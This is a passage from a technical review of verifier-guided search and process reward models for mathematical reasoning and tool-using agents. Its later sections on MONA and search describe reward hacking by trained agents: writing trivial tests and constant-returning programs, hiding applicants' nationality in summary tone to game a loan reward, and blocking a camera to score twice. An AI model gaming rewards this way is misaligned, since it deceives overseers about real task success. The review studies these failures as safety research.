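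Wang and colleagues' search generates text in blocks of 4,096 tokens, samples two continuations of each prefix, and keeps half of the candidates. The guided responses averaged 11,219 tokens, fewer than three full blocks, so the evaluator made only a few selections per response. They also counted the evaluator's computation and estimated it at well under 1% of the computation used to generate the text.

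The table shows average accuracy on four high-school mathematics competitions, with the 1.5-billion-parameter model as the base policy and a budget of 256 generations. In both columns, the final answer comes from a vote weighted by the evaluator's scores.

| Evaluator | Sampling complete traces, % | Searching in blocks, % |
|---|---|---|
| Value model, 1.5B | 43.2 | 45.7 |
| Preference-trained reward model, 1.5B | 40.6 | 42.3 |
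| Math-Shepherd PRM, 7B | 41.2 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 39.8 | 40.2 |
| None (majority vote) | 39.7 | – |

A single trace from the base policy is right 19.4% of the time. Majority voting adds 20.3 percentage points, weighting the votes with the value model adds another 3.5, and searching with the value model adds 2.5 more. The four competitions have 120 problems in total, so the gain from search is three problems. Wang and colleagues compared block sizes and beam settings on one of these competitions, which may make the gain look slightly larger than it would be on new problems.

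With the same weighted vote at the end, search was less accurate when it selected blocks at random than when value scores guided the selection, so the scores contain useful information about unfinished traces. But search had no advantage over sampling when the final answer was the single highest-scoring one. The benefit of search apparently depended on voting to limit the effect of a single overrated trace.

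Part of the gain may come from more responses finishing within the length limit. Up to half of the base policy's responses reached the limit without an answer, and the training labels counted these as failures, so the evaluator learned to predict whether a trace would finish within the limit as well as whether its answer would be right. Guided responses were about 12% shorter on average.

The same evaluator also improved the results of larger models, although its training completions came only from the smallest one. With a 7-billion-parameter model and 128 generations, search reached 56.4%, compared with 50.5% for a majority vote. With a 14-billion-parameter model and 64 generations, search reached 61.0% and the majority vote 59.6%, but on one of the competitions search did worse, with 59.6% against 67.0%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the largest model's traces differed more from those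 the evaluator was trained on, but using fewer generations could also have reduced the gain.

### When more traces favour sampling

In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct finished trace. They used Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B as base policies. The evaluators were either models trained on copied outcome labels or PRMs trained on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels.

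The table shows beam search's coverage minus plain sampling's on MATH, in percentage points, for DeepSeekMath 7B. Level 5 contains the hardest problems. The models in the last column were trained only on levels 1 to 4.

| Evaluator | Finished traces | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 | Level 5, not in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-trained | 1 | +11.6 | +21.3 | +7.0 | +1.2 |
| Outcome-trained | 32 | −3.1 | −15.6 | −23.9 | −32.8 |
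| PRM | 1 | +8.5 | +12.1 | +2.5 | +5.0 |
| PRM | 32 | −11.6 | −42.5 | −37.8 | −39.1 |

Search had higher coverage than plain sampling at every level with one finished trace, where coverage is the same as accuracy, but lower coverage at every level with 32. Comparing equal numbers of finished traces favored search in one respect, because search generated eight candidates for every prefix it kept. It therefore produced roughly eight times as much text as plain sampling, and it also needed evaluator calls.

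Comparing the methods by coverage favours sampling. Coverage credits a method for any right answer it produces, even if nobody could pick that answer out from the wrong ones. Independent samples are also more varied than traces from a beam search, which often share an opening and fail together. This helps explain why Yu and colleagues found the largest losses from search on harder problems, whereas Snell and colleagues, who judged the answer each method selected, found gains on fairly hard ones.

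Yu and colleagues traced most of the failures to selection. They examined searches in which the outcome-trained evaluators kept 8 of 64 candidates. In 77% to 89% of those that failed, depending on the model and problem set, the search at some step produced prefixes that could still lead to the right answer but kept none of them. They identified these prefixes with hard rollout labels, using 4 completions per prefix on GSM8K and 16 on MATH. With 16 completions, a prefix with a success rate of only 5% gets a positive label 56% of the time, so discarding a positively labeled prefix was not always a mistake.

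They also looked at the first selection alone, with up to 256 candidates. As the number of candidates grew, more problems had at least one promising prefix, but the number of problems for which the evaluator kept one barely increased and sometimes fell.

### Why more candidates can make a choice worse

Over-optimisation means selecting so strongly on an imperfect score that true success levels off or falls. It happens because the highest score is often partly the result of an error in that candidate's favour. The more candidates there are, the larger this error is likely to be.

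Suppose one prefix is viable, meaning it can still lead to the right answer, and has a true score of 1. All the others have a true score of 0. The evaluator adds independent, normally distributed noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 to each score, and the search keeps the prefix with the highest noisy score.

| Candidates | Viable prefixes | Average score of the best bad prefix | Chance of keeping a viable prefix | Chance with a random choice |
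|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.85 | 55% | 25% |
| 16 | 1 | 1.74 | 26% | 6% |
| 16 | 4 | 1.63 | 67% | 25% |

With 3 bad prefixes, the highest-scoring one averages 0.85, slightly below the viable prefix's average of 1. With 15, the highest-scoring one averages 1.74, so the evaluator usually picks a bad prefix. The evaluator is equally accurate in both cases and still does better than chance, but its choice is less reliable with the larger set.

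This comparison holds the number of viable prefixes at one. A policy that samples more candidates usually produces more viable ones, as in the last row, where a quarter of the candidates are viable and the chance of a good choice rises to 67%. If every candidate has the same probability of being viable and the noise is the same for all, more candidates never reduce the chance of a good choice, because a prefix with a very high score is more likely to be viable than one with a moderately high score.

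The falling accuracy that Snell and colleagues saw on easy questions must therefore have another cause, such as certain kinds of text that the evaluator consistently overrates. A larger search finds such text more often. Suppose the policy writes an empty, repetitive step once in a thousand attempts, and the evaluator always scores it above everything else. Such a step appears in 0.4% of sets of 4 candidates and 23% of sets of 256.

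### Joo and Klabjan's theorem

Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, prove a general version of the one-step example. They treat a score as the sum of the true value, a bounded bias and normally distributed noise that is independent for each candidate. Let $n_v$ be the number of viable candidates and $n_b$ the number of others, both at least 1. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise and $\Gamma$ the largest lead that any viable candidate has over any other before the noise is added. For a greedy search, which keeps only the highest-scoring prefix, and for every number $a$,

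$$P(\text{the search keeps a non-viable prefix}) \;\ge\; \Phi(a)^{n_v}\left[1-\Phi\!\left(a+\frac{\Gamma}{\sigma}\right)^{n_b}\right],$$

where $\Phi(a)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $a$.

The first factor is the probability that no viable candidate has noise above $a\sigma$. The second is the probability that at least one non-viable candidate has noise above $a\sigma + \Gamma$, enough to overcome even the largest lead. If both happen, a non-viable candidate gets the highest score.

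In the example, $\Gamma$ and $\sigma$ are both 1. With the best choice of $a$, the theorem guarantees a failure rate of at least 22% with 3 bad prefixes and 49% with 15. The actual rates are 45% and 74%. The bound is loose, but it rises when there are more non-viable candidates, fewer viable ones, a smaller lead or more noise.

The theorem does not fully support the abstract's claim that non-viable prefixes become more likely to receive misleadingly high scores as reasoning gets deeper. Joo and Klabjan assume that neither the noise nor the limit on the bias grows with depth, because evaluation should get easier as the answer gets closer. If the numbers of candidates and the lead stay the same, less noise lowers the bound for each later step. The risk per step would have to rise for some other reason, such as a policy that proposes fewer viable steps late in a trace.

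What they do prove is that the risk accumulates. If $\delta_t$ is a lower bound on the chance of losing the last viable prefix at step $t$, the chance of still having one after $T$ steps is at most

$$(1-\delta_1)(1-\delta_2)\cdots(1-\delta_T).$$

(In their full statement, the bounds can depend on earlier steps, so the right-hand side is an average over search histories.) If the risk falls steadily from 10% at the first step to 1% at the tenth, the search still fails 43% of the time. The same reasoning may help explain why Wang and colleagues got worse results with shorter blocks, which require more selections per trace.

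Joo and Klabjan call a prefix viable if at least one continuation, however improbable, reaches the right answer. Nearly all prefixes are viable for a model that can correct its own mistakes, so selecting a bad one usually lowers the chance of success without reducing it to zero.

### Keeping prefixes that differ

Joo and Klabjan's remedy, maximin search, changes how beam search chooses which prefixes to keep. Instead of the $m$ candidates with the highest scores, it keeps the set $S$ of $m$ candidates that maximises

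$$\sum_{i\in S} s_i \;-\; B\sqrt{\sum_{i\in S}\sum_{j\in S} K_{ij}}.$$

Here $s_i$ is the evaluator's score for candidate $i$, and $K_{ij}$ measures the similarity of two candidates on a scale from 0 to 1, using the PRM's internal representation of each. The constant $B$ sets how little the search relies on the scores.

The reasoning is that an evaluator that overrates one prefix probably overrates similar ones too. If its errors vary smoothly between similar prefixes and their overall size is at most $B$, the second term equals the largest total error the chosen set could have. The search therefore picks the set whose worst-case total score is highest, which gives the method its name.

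Suppose two nearly identical prefixes score 0.90 and 0.88, an unrelated one scores 0.60, and the search keeps two. With $B = 1$, the similar pair has a total of 1.78 and a penalty of 2, for a net score of −0.22. The prefixes scoring 0.90 and 0.60 have a total of 1.50 and a penalty of 1.41, for a net score of 0.09. Maximin search keeps the second pair, so it still has an alternative if the similar prefixes' scores are too high.

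The theorem concerns independent noise, while the remedy, a penalty, guards against errors that similar prefixes share. When the search keeps only one prefix, which is the main case the theorem covers, the penalty is the same for every choice and so has no effect.

Joo and Klabjan tested maximin search with two small language models, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, and a 1.5-billion-parameter PRM. They used GSM8K, MATH-500 and the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, with budgets of 16 and 64 parallel traces. The baselines included best-of-N and ordinary PRM-guided beam search. The budgets exclude evaluator calls, which favours both kinds of guided search over best-of-N. Choosing prefixes by the maximin rule added about 0.3% to the running time of ordinary guided search.

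They report average relative gains of 17–35% over ordinary guided search and the best result in 14 of 16 settings, including four ties. However, averaging the relative gains in their results table for each model and budget gives only 3–28%, or 1.3–4.0 percentage points. Part of the discrepancy may come from one AIME result, which rises from 6.7% to 13.3% in the text but from 7.8% to 8.9% in the table. Each AIME competition has only 30 problems, so a few lucky answers can produce a large relative gain.

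The MATH-500 results are more informative because they cover 500 problems. With a budget of 64 and the Qwen model, maximin search reached 78.8%, ordinary guided search 76.6% and best-of-N sampling 76.8%. With the Phi model, the figures were 70.2%, 66.4% and 65.8%. Ordinary guided search was about level with best-of-N, and the new maximin selection rule put guided search ahead of best-of-N by 2.0 points with Qwen and 4.4 with Phi.

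Joo and Klabjan also added noise to the PRM's scores on 100 of these problems. When the noise had a standard deviation of 1, ordinary guided search lost 12.7% of its accuracy, while maximin search lost 1.4%.

### Wider beams

A simpler protection is to keep more prefixes. In the example with one viable prefix among 16, keeping the four highest-scoring prefixes raises the viable one's chance of survival from 26% to 61%. Joo and Klabjan similarly extend their bound to a beam of width $w$, where the search fails only if at least $w$ non-viable prefixes outscore every viable one.

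If the number of candidates is fixed, a wider beam leaves fewer continuations for each kept prefix, which makes the search more like plain sampling. Wang and colleagues got their best results with two continuations per prefix, whereas Snell and colleagues used four in their comparison by difficulty. Yu and colleagues found that wider beams brought the evaluator's first selection closer to a perfect selection, but a significant gap remained even when the search kept 16 prefixes.

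### Smaller budgets where candidates agree

*Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a beam search on GSM8K with Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, most continuations of the same prefix were nearly duplicates, and prefixes with more similar continuations tended to lead to fewer distinct answers. The paper's method therefore measures how much the candidate steps after a prefix differ. It uses the full budget when they differ, and saves computation when they are alike by keeping only the highest-scoring candidates and sampling fewer continuations from each.

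With Qwen3-32B on MATH-500, this reduced the text generated by a tree search from 134,000 tokens to 14,000, and accuracy rose from 88% to 89%. The advertised saving of up to 90% comes from this search, which used the language model's own confidence as its score. Other savings were much smaller. In a PRM-guided beam search with Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, the method saved about 10% of the tokens on MATH-500, and accuracy fell from 59.3% to 58.0%.

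Huang and colleagues also report that running times fell by a factor of up to nine. Their main results compare searches only with other searches, so they do not show whether the faster search beats plain sampling. The method also does not correct the evaluator's scores. If all the candidates contain the same mistake, it uses less computation on that part of the tree but cannot detect the mistake.

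### Going back to an earlier prefix

A search that can return to an earlier prefix can recover from a bad selection. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) studies this backtracking theoretically and notes that an earlier method used several hand-set parameters to decide when and how often to backtrack.

It draws on a random walk that Sinclair and Jerrum developed in 1989 to turn approximate counts of a problem's solutions into approximately uniform samples of them. A version for written traces shows why backtracking can tolerate scoring errors. At a prefix $s$, the walk moves to a next step $a$ with weight $\pi(a\mid s)\,\hat V(s\oplus a)$ and back to the previous prefix with weight $\hat V(s)$. The probability of going back is then

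$$\frac{\hat V(s)}{\hat V(s)+\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\hat V(s\oplus a)}.$$

If the evaluator returns exact values, the sum equals $\hat V(s)$, and the walk goes back half the time. If the evaluator instead overrates a prefix at 0.8 while the possible next steps have an average score of 0.2, the walk goes back with probability 0.8, so it tends to leave the overrated prefix soon. This works only if the evaluator scores the later prefixes more accurately, because overrating them as well would remove the extra tendency to go back.

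Backtracking also takes more computation, because even with exact scores, half the moves from unfinished prefixes undo earlier ones. A language model can't list every possible next step, so a practical version has to estimate the sum from a sample of steps, which adds more noise.

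## Agents that act over many steps: forecasting outcomes or approving steps

A search over written reasoning can return to an earlier prefix because a deleted step has no effect outside the text. An agent, here a language model that calls tools such as a web browser or a file system, may take actions it can't undo by returning to an earlier prefix, such as sending an email or overwriting a file. A search over actions therefore can't always try several and keep the best, and often has to score them before carrying any out.

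The agent also can't be sure what an action will do. In written reasoning the next prefix is just the old text plus the new step. For an agent it also contains an observation $o$, such as a web page or an error message, so the value of an action is an average over the observations that might follow:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \sum_o P(o \mid s,a)\, V^\pi(s \oplus a \oplus o).$$

Suppose a query has a 30% chance of finding the right document, and the agent succeeds 90% of the time with the document and 10% of the time without it. Before the query runs, its value is $0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.34$. Afterwards the value is either 0.9 or 0.1, so scoring the action in advance leaves uncertainty that running the query would remove.

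The agent's observation shows only part of the environment. *WebOperator* (2025), which describes a tree search for web agents, gives database entries and browser cookies as examples of what the agent can't see. Two runs with identical histories can therefore have different chances of success. The grade may also come only after dozens more calls.

### Scoring actions on the web and in code

WebOperator's PRM gives each candidate action a score between 0 and 1 before the agent executes it. Following an earlier evaluator, Web-Shepherd, it turns the instruction and the first page into a checklist of subgoals, then judges how much the action contributes to completing them. How well the score reflects an action's later benefits depends on the checklist. For example, if the checklist for buying a kettle includes filtering by colour, the evaluator can credit a click on the filter long before the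 purchase. But it may undervalue logging in if the checklist omits that step, even though the purchase depends on it.

*TGPO* (2025) trains web agents with a reward that includes the estimated number of steps left to the goal, which it calculates from a tree of attempts. It also penalises repeated actions and rewards effective actions and valid formatting. Other evaluators judge the quality of a single step. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) describes one that applies principles such as relevance and consistency, and another that scores search queries for novelty and usefulness. It notes that neither was tested on questions that take dozens of searches and page visits, where credit for single steps matters most.

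For agents that write machine-learning programs, running each program to get its validation score takes the most computation. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) replaces the run with a model's estimate of the probability that a new program beats the best one so far. A tree search can back this probability up the tree as it would a real score, without executing any candidate until the final submission. The model evaluates each program as written, so a weak draft gets a low score even if it would be easy to improve. The search can raise the draft's value only after generating improved versions, and because no programs run during the search, there are no measured results to correct a mistaken estimate.

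### How well evaluators judge tool calls

*ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 984 pairs of tool calls drawn from four existing benchmarks. Each pair consists of a correct action and a plausible wrong one that follow the same history, so guessing gives 50%. For some pairs, a model followed a reference solution up to a certain step and then proposed a different action. For others, a model attempted the whole task and failed, and a language model marked the first wrong step and wrote a correction. Three language models then voted on whether the action labelled correct was better. Human judgements agreed with the result 96% of the time in a sample of 100 verified pairs.

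These labels partly account for how an action affects later steps. In one case, a user asks an agent to copy files into a folder. Copying them directly is labeled wrong because the copy tool accepts only names in the current directory, so the call fails. Changing directory first is labeled correct, although it copies nothing and helps only through later calls. The label therefore resembles the correct-and-helpful labels used for written reasoning.

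The table gives the percentage of pairs judged correctly. The three ToolPRM models are Li and colleagues' own evaluators, all fine-tuned from Qwen3-4B.

| Evaluator | GTA | ToolTalk | BFCL | ToolSandbox | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5-haiku | 91.5 | 93.0 | 45.9 | 70.0 | 75.1 |
| GPT-5 | 87.3 | 82.5 | 44.1 | 83.7 | 74.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 63.5 | 66.2 | 30.1 | 37.8 | 49.4 |
| Web-Shepherd, 8B | 52.0 | 64.0 | 37.5 | 43.4 | 49.2 |
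| Math-Shepherd, 7B | 59.3 | 33.6 | 53.0 | 57.7 | 50.9 |
| ToolPRM, direct answer | 38.1 | 65.1 | 47.7 | 77.7 | 57.1 |
| ToolPRM, written reasoning | 55.1 | 56.9 | 57.7 | 83.0 | 63.2 |
| ToolPRM, reinforcement learning | 84.7 | 73.3 | 86.4 | 70.0 | 78.6 |

PRMs for mathematics and web navigation did about as well as guessing, so their training did not carry over to general tool use. The ToolPRM trained by reinforcement learning has the best average, but Li and colleagues trained it on part of the BFCL and ToolSandbox pairs. On GTA and ToolTalk, which they kept out of training, it averages 79.0%, behind GPT-5 at 84.9% and Claude at 92.3%. It still scored 14 points higher than Qwen3-4B on those two benchmarks, while the two ToolPRMs trained only to imitate labelled examples scored below the model they started from.

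GPT-5 and Claude did worse than guessing on BFCL, although both had voted on the labels. Either many BFCL pairs entered the benchmark after split votes, or the models answer differently when choosing between two actions than when confirming that one is better. In either case, the ToolPRM's 40-point lead on BFCL may partly reflect conventions it learned from similar pairs.

Li and colleagues also used the evaluators to choose among eight samples on GTA and BFCL. Evaluators with higher accuracy on the benchmark produced larger gains, and those below 50% often made the agent worse. The benchmark compares two actions after the same history, as a one-step search must. But its averages combine pairs from all positions in a task, so they don't show whether accuracy falls when many calls remain.

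### Credit for making the answer easier to give

Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, score the prefixes of a search agent without training an evaluator. After each tool call, a frozen language model reads the history and assigns a probability to the known right answer. Let $\bar\ell_k$ be the average log-probability per token of that answer after $k$ calls. The remaining gap is $d_k = -\bar\ell_k + \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a small constant, and the value and the credit for the next call are

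$$V_k = \log d_0 - \log d_k, \qquad c_k = V_{k+1} - V_k = \log d_k - \log d_{k+1}.$$

A call that halves the gap receives a credit of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, wherever it comes in the trace. Like advantages, the credits add up to the total change in value, so redundant calls can't increase the sum.

This value has a shorter reach than the probability of eventual success. It measures how well a fixed model could answer now, with no more calls. Suppose a query returns a list of links, the agent opens one and finds half of what it needs, and a search within the page halves the gap again. The credits are 0, 0.69 and 0.69, and the query that made the rest possible gets nothing. Tao and colleagues therefore give each call a weighted average of its own credit and the next two, with a discount factor of 0.8. The query then earns

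$$\frac{0 + 0.8 \times 0.69 + 0.64 \times 0.69}{1 + 0.8 + 0.64} \approx 0.41,$$

before a further term that passes the final outcome back to the last few calls.

They used these credits alongside outcome rewards to train agents by reinforcement learning. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard research questions with a fixed collection of documents, Qwen3-4B rose from 7.2% to 35.6%. Outcome rewards alone accounted for most of that rise, taking it to 30.0%. A 30-billion-parameter model rose from 8.4% to 36.4% with outcome rewards and to 42.6% with TRACE, though another outcome-based method reached 39.7%. Averaging over too many later calls removed the benefit. With the longest window tested, the smaller model reached only 28.9%, slightly below its result with outcome rewards alone. Tao and colleagues caution that their controlled comparisons are single training runs.

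TRACE can't guide a search on a new question, because computing its score requires knowing the right answer. Guiding one would require a second model trained to predict the credits from the history alone.

### Why a shallow search can still favour long plans

A search that looks only one step ahead can still favor steps that raise the reward much later if its evaluator has learned from final outcomes, so a small search depth is not a reliable safety measure in that case. Suppose a coding agent writes its own tests and then a program, and its reward is the share of those tests that the program passes. It succeeds 60% of the time after writing thorough tests and 95% of the time after writing trivial ones. An accurate evaluator scores the thorough tests 0.60 and the trivial tests 0.95, so a one-step search chooses the trivial tests. No part of the system has to represent the plan of writing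 easy tests in order to pass them later, because the evaluator has learned from the training data that trivial tests lead to higher reward and scores them accordingly when they are written.

If the completing policy wrote equally careful programs after both kinds of test, and passed equally often, the evaluator would have no basis for scoring the trivial tests higher. A preparatory step gets credit only when the completing policy later benefits from it.

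As with written reasoning, the score covers effects only up to the point where the outcome is graded, unless the grade itself estimates later effects. If a manager grades a sales agent's calls each afternoon by the business she expects from the customer over the next year, an evaluator trained on those grades learns to predict her forecast. It will favour steps that she thinks build a lasting relationship, even though each call was graded the day it took place.

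Replacing outcome rewards with step rewards does not remove this foresight if training adds the step rewards up. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) shows formally that an action's cumulative value matters rather than its own score, so a policy can gain by taking an action that scores poorly now but leads to better scores later. The paper also gives a condition under which maximising step rewards still leads to the best final outcome. Roughly, the best action for the outcome must always have a higher cumulative step reward than any worse action. This property is desirable for performance but a concern for safety, because a step reward designed to preserve the best behaviour under the outcome reward will also preserve any exploit that the outcome reward favours.

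### Approval with nothing passed back

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose to break this link. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, trains a policy on one step at a time. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action that maximises the immediate reward plus the value of what follows. MONA replaces that value with an overseer's approval:

$$\text{ordinary: } \arg\max_a\bigl[r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,V(s')\bigr], \qquad \text{MONA: } \arg\max_a\bigl[r(s,a) + r^A(s,a)\bigr].$$

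Here $s'$ is the next state, and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, made without observing what the action leads to. Training does not credit the action with any later reward or approval. Filan (2025), introducing an interview with co-author David Lindner, describes the target as a human's sense of whether an action is generally good.

MONA is designed to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps. Farquhar and colleagues compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. Both methods used the same rewards for each step and differed only in how far back training passed those rewards.

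In the first environment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program. Another language model graded the tests for validity and correctness but not for coverage, and the program's reward was the share of these tests that it passed. After about 500 updates of ordinary training, the agent learned to repeat one trivial test. For a sorting problem, it tested a list that was already sorted and wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. Later it wrote programs that returned a constant. The MONA agent received less measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests, a result based on ten runs of each method.

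The second environment was a loan review. The agent summarised an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality predicted the rewarded decision perfectly, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With rewards of 1 and −1, decisions based on cash flow average 0.4. MONA agents reached about that level. Ordinary agents exceeded it by hiding nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Changing only the nationality in the application made the ordinary agents' performance fall sharply, but not the MONA agents'.

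A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summaries, but it contributed little. In one experiment the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, rewarding such mentions, and ordinary agents still hid the nationality in the tone. The difference between the methods therefore came mainly from cutting the link between the decision's reward and the summary.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid in which an agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. An agent that first blocks the camera with a box can push in both boxes and collect twice the reward. Training that optimised only one step ahead produced the intended behaviour, while longer horizons produced more camera-blocking. When blocking the camera took more boxes, and so more steps, the hack appeared only at longer horizons. MONA also removed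 the behaviour from a policy that began training by always blocking the camera, so it can work even after an agent has learned the trick.

### Rollouts bring the hack back

Another experiment by Farquhar and colleagues is directly relevant to PRMs trained with rollout labels. In the loan task, they replaced the overseer's approval with the result of a rollout. A frozen model read each summary and made the decision, and the reward for that decision was used as the summary's approval. Although training still optimised one step at a time, the agent learned to convey nationality through tone because the tone influenced the frozen model.

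A rollout label is built in the same way, with the completing policy in place of the frozen model. The label therefore contains the later outcome, even if nothing else in training passes that outcome back to earlier steps. An evaluator trained on these labels would not provide MONA's protection, even if it were called a process reward model and used one step at a time.

### What the method costs, and attempts to extend it

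MONA by design does not optimise total reward, so a policy trained with it will normally earn less than one trained to maximise that total. Some of the lost reward may come from good strategies that the overseer could not foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose reward hacks they thought developers could still detect and correct.

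How much useful behaviour the agent keeps depends on the approval. In Camera Dropbox, training with noisy approval needed a longer horizon to solve the task well, and with no approval the agent needed a longer horizon to solve it at all. The method does not always show an advantage. In a fourth environment, where two agents bid against each other in repeated auctions, the researchers expected ordinary training to produce collusion. The agents explored collusion but settled on honest bidding under both methods.

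*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) re-analysed the released results of the neural-network version. Ordinary training ended with camera-blocking in 91.5% of cases and the intended behaviour in 7.7%, while MONA ended with 0.0% and 99.9%. This confirms the published contrast from the original data, without a new full training run.

Heath also replaced the exact approval with a learned one, which is closer to what a real system would use. Two simple classifiers predicted whether an action belonged to intended or hacking behaviour, and the approval was the difference between their outputs. The best run had no observed hacking, but it showed the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings had a single run. As Heath acknowledges, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity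 to hack, so the result can't show that learned approval is safe.

### The overseer forecasts too

An overseer who approves a step because it will be useful later is also forecasting an outcome. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds an optimal policy if the approval equals the value function of the best possible policy, and that it does at least as well as an expert if the approval equals that expert's value function. Both results hold for the same reason that one-step search works well when its values are exact. An approval score can therefore have as long an evaluator horizon as any outcome-trained score.

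The reply is that the forecast in an approval label comes only from what the overseer expected, whereas an outcome label records what happened, including effects that nobody understood. In the programming task, the overseer's reward for writing tests ignored coverage, so it did not penalise trivial tests. But it also gave the agent no reason to prefer them, because it left out their later benefit. The overseer did not have to recognise the hack for this to work. In a post about the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah accordingly claim only that the agent's long-term plans follow strategies humans can predict.

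This reply limits how well an overseer should forecast and what they should forecast. More accurate approval helped in Camera Dropbox, but the researchers computed that approval from a reward that penalised the second box, so it was accurate about the intended goal. Real overseers have no such function, and if they instead get better at predicting the measured reward, the protection weakens. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an overseer who consults a prediction market in the loan task. Traders might notice the nationality hidden in a summary, correctly predict a high reward, and so raise approval for the summaries that the method should discourage. The researchers expect the safest useful approval to come from an overseer who judges how helpful an action will be without seeing what the agent does next. They rank approval based on simulated outcomes as less safe, and an overseer who waits for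 the real outcome recreates ordinary reinforcement learning.

The reply also does not address deception within a single step. An agent can still gain by making one action look better than it is, or by writing a program that hard-codes the expected test answers. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that even with the incentive removed, a policy may pursue multi-step hacks for reasons that this training did not create, a concern they attribute to the researcher Richard Ngo.

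### Trained policies and search

The evidence for approval as a safety measure comes from experiments that changed the policy's weights through training, and TRACE's results also come from training. ToolPRMBench's best-of-8 check uses evaluators to select samples, but it measures task performance, not reward hacking. None of these experiments compares the number of reward hacks when the same base policy and shallow search are used with an outcome-trained evaluator and with an approval-trained one.

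The results might not fully carry over from training to search, because training can make a rare action common, while a search chooses only among the actions that the base policy proposes. If the policy proposes a hacking step 1% of the time, a set of 16 candidates has about a 15% chance of containing one, so even an evaluator that always prefers hacking steps would select one in at most about 15% of searches. A search with few candidates may therefore show less hacking than a policy trained on the same score. But a base policy that has already learned from outcome rewards may propose hacking steps often, and an evaluator that approves steps would then have to reject them rather than merely not encourage them.

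MONA's protection also depends on search depth, because it requires that no action gain from approval given later. A beam search that adds up approvals, or a tree search that backs them up, would break this rule, since an early step could be chosen because it makes later steps easier to approve. Deeper search would then play the same role as the longer training horizons in Camera Dropbox, where the camera-blocking returned. Testing this would require an environment with a known multi-step hack, human or model approval given before each action runs, and searches of several depths with the same base policy.
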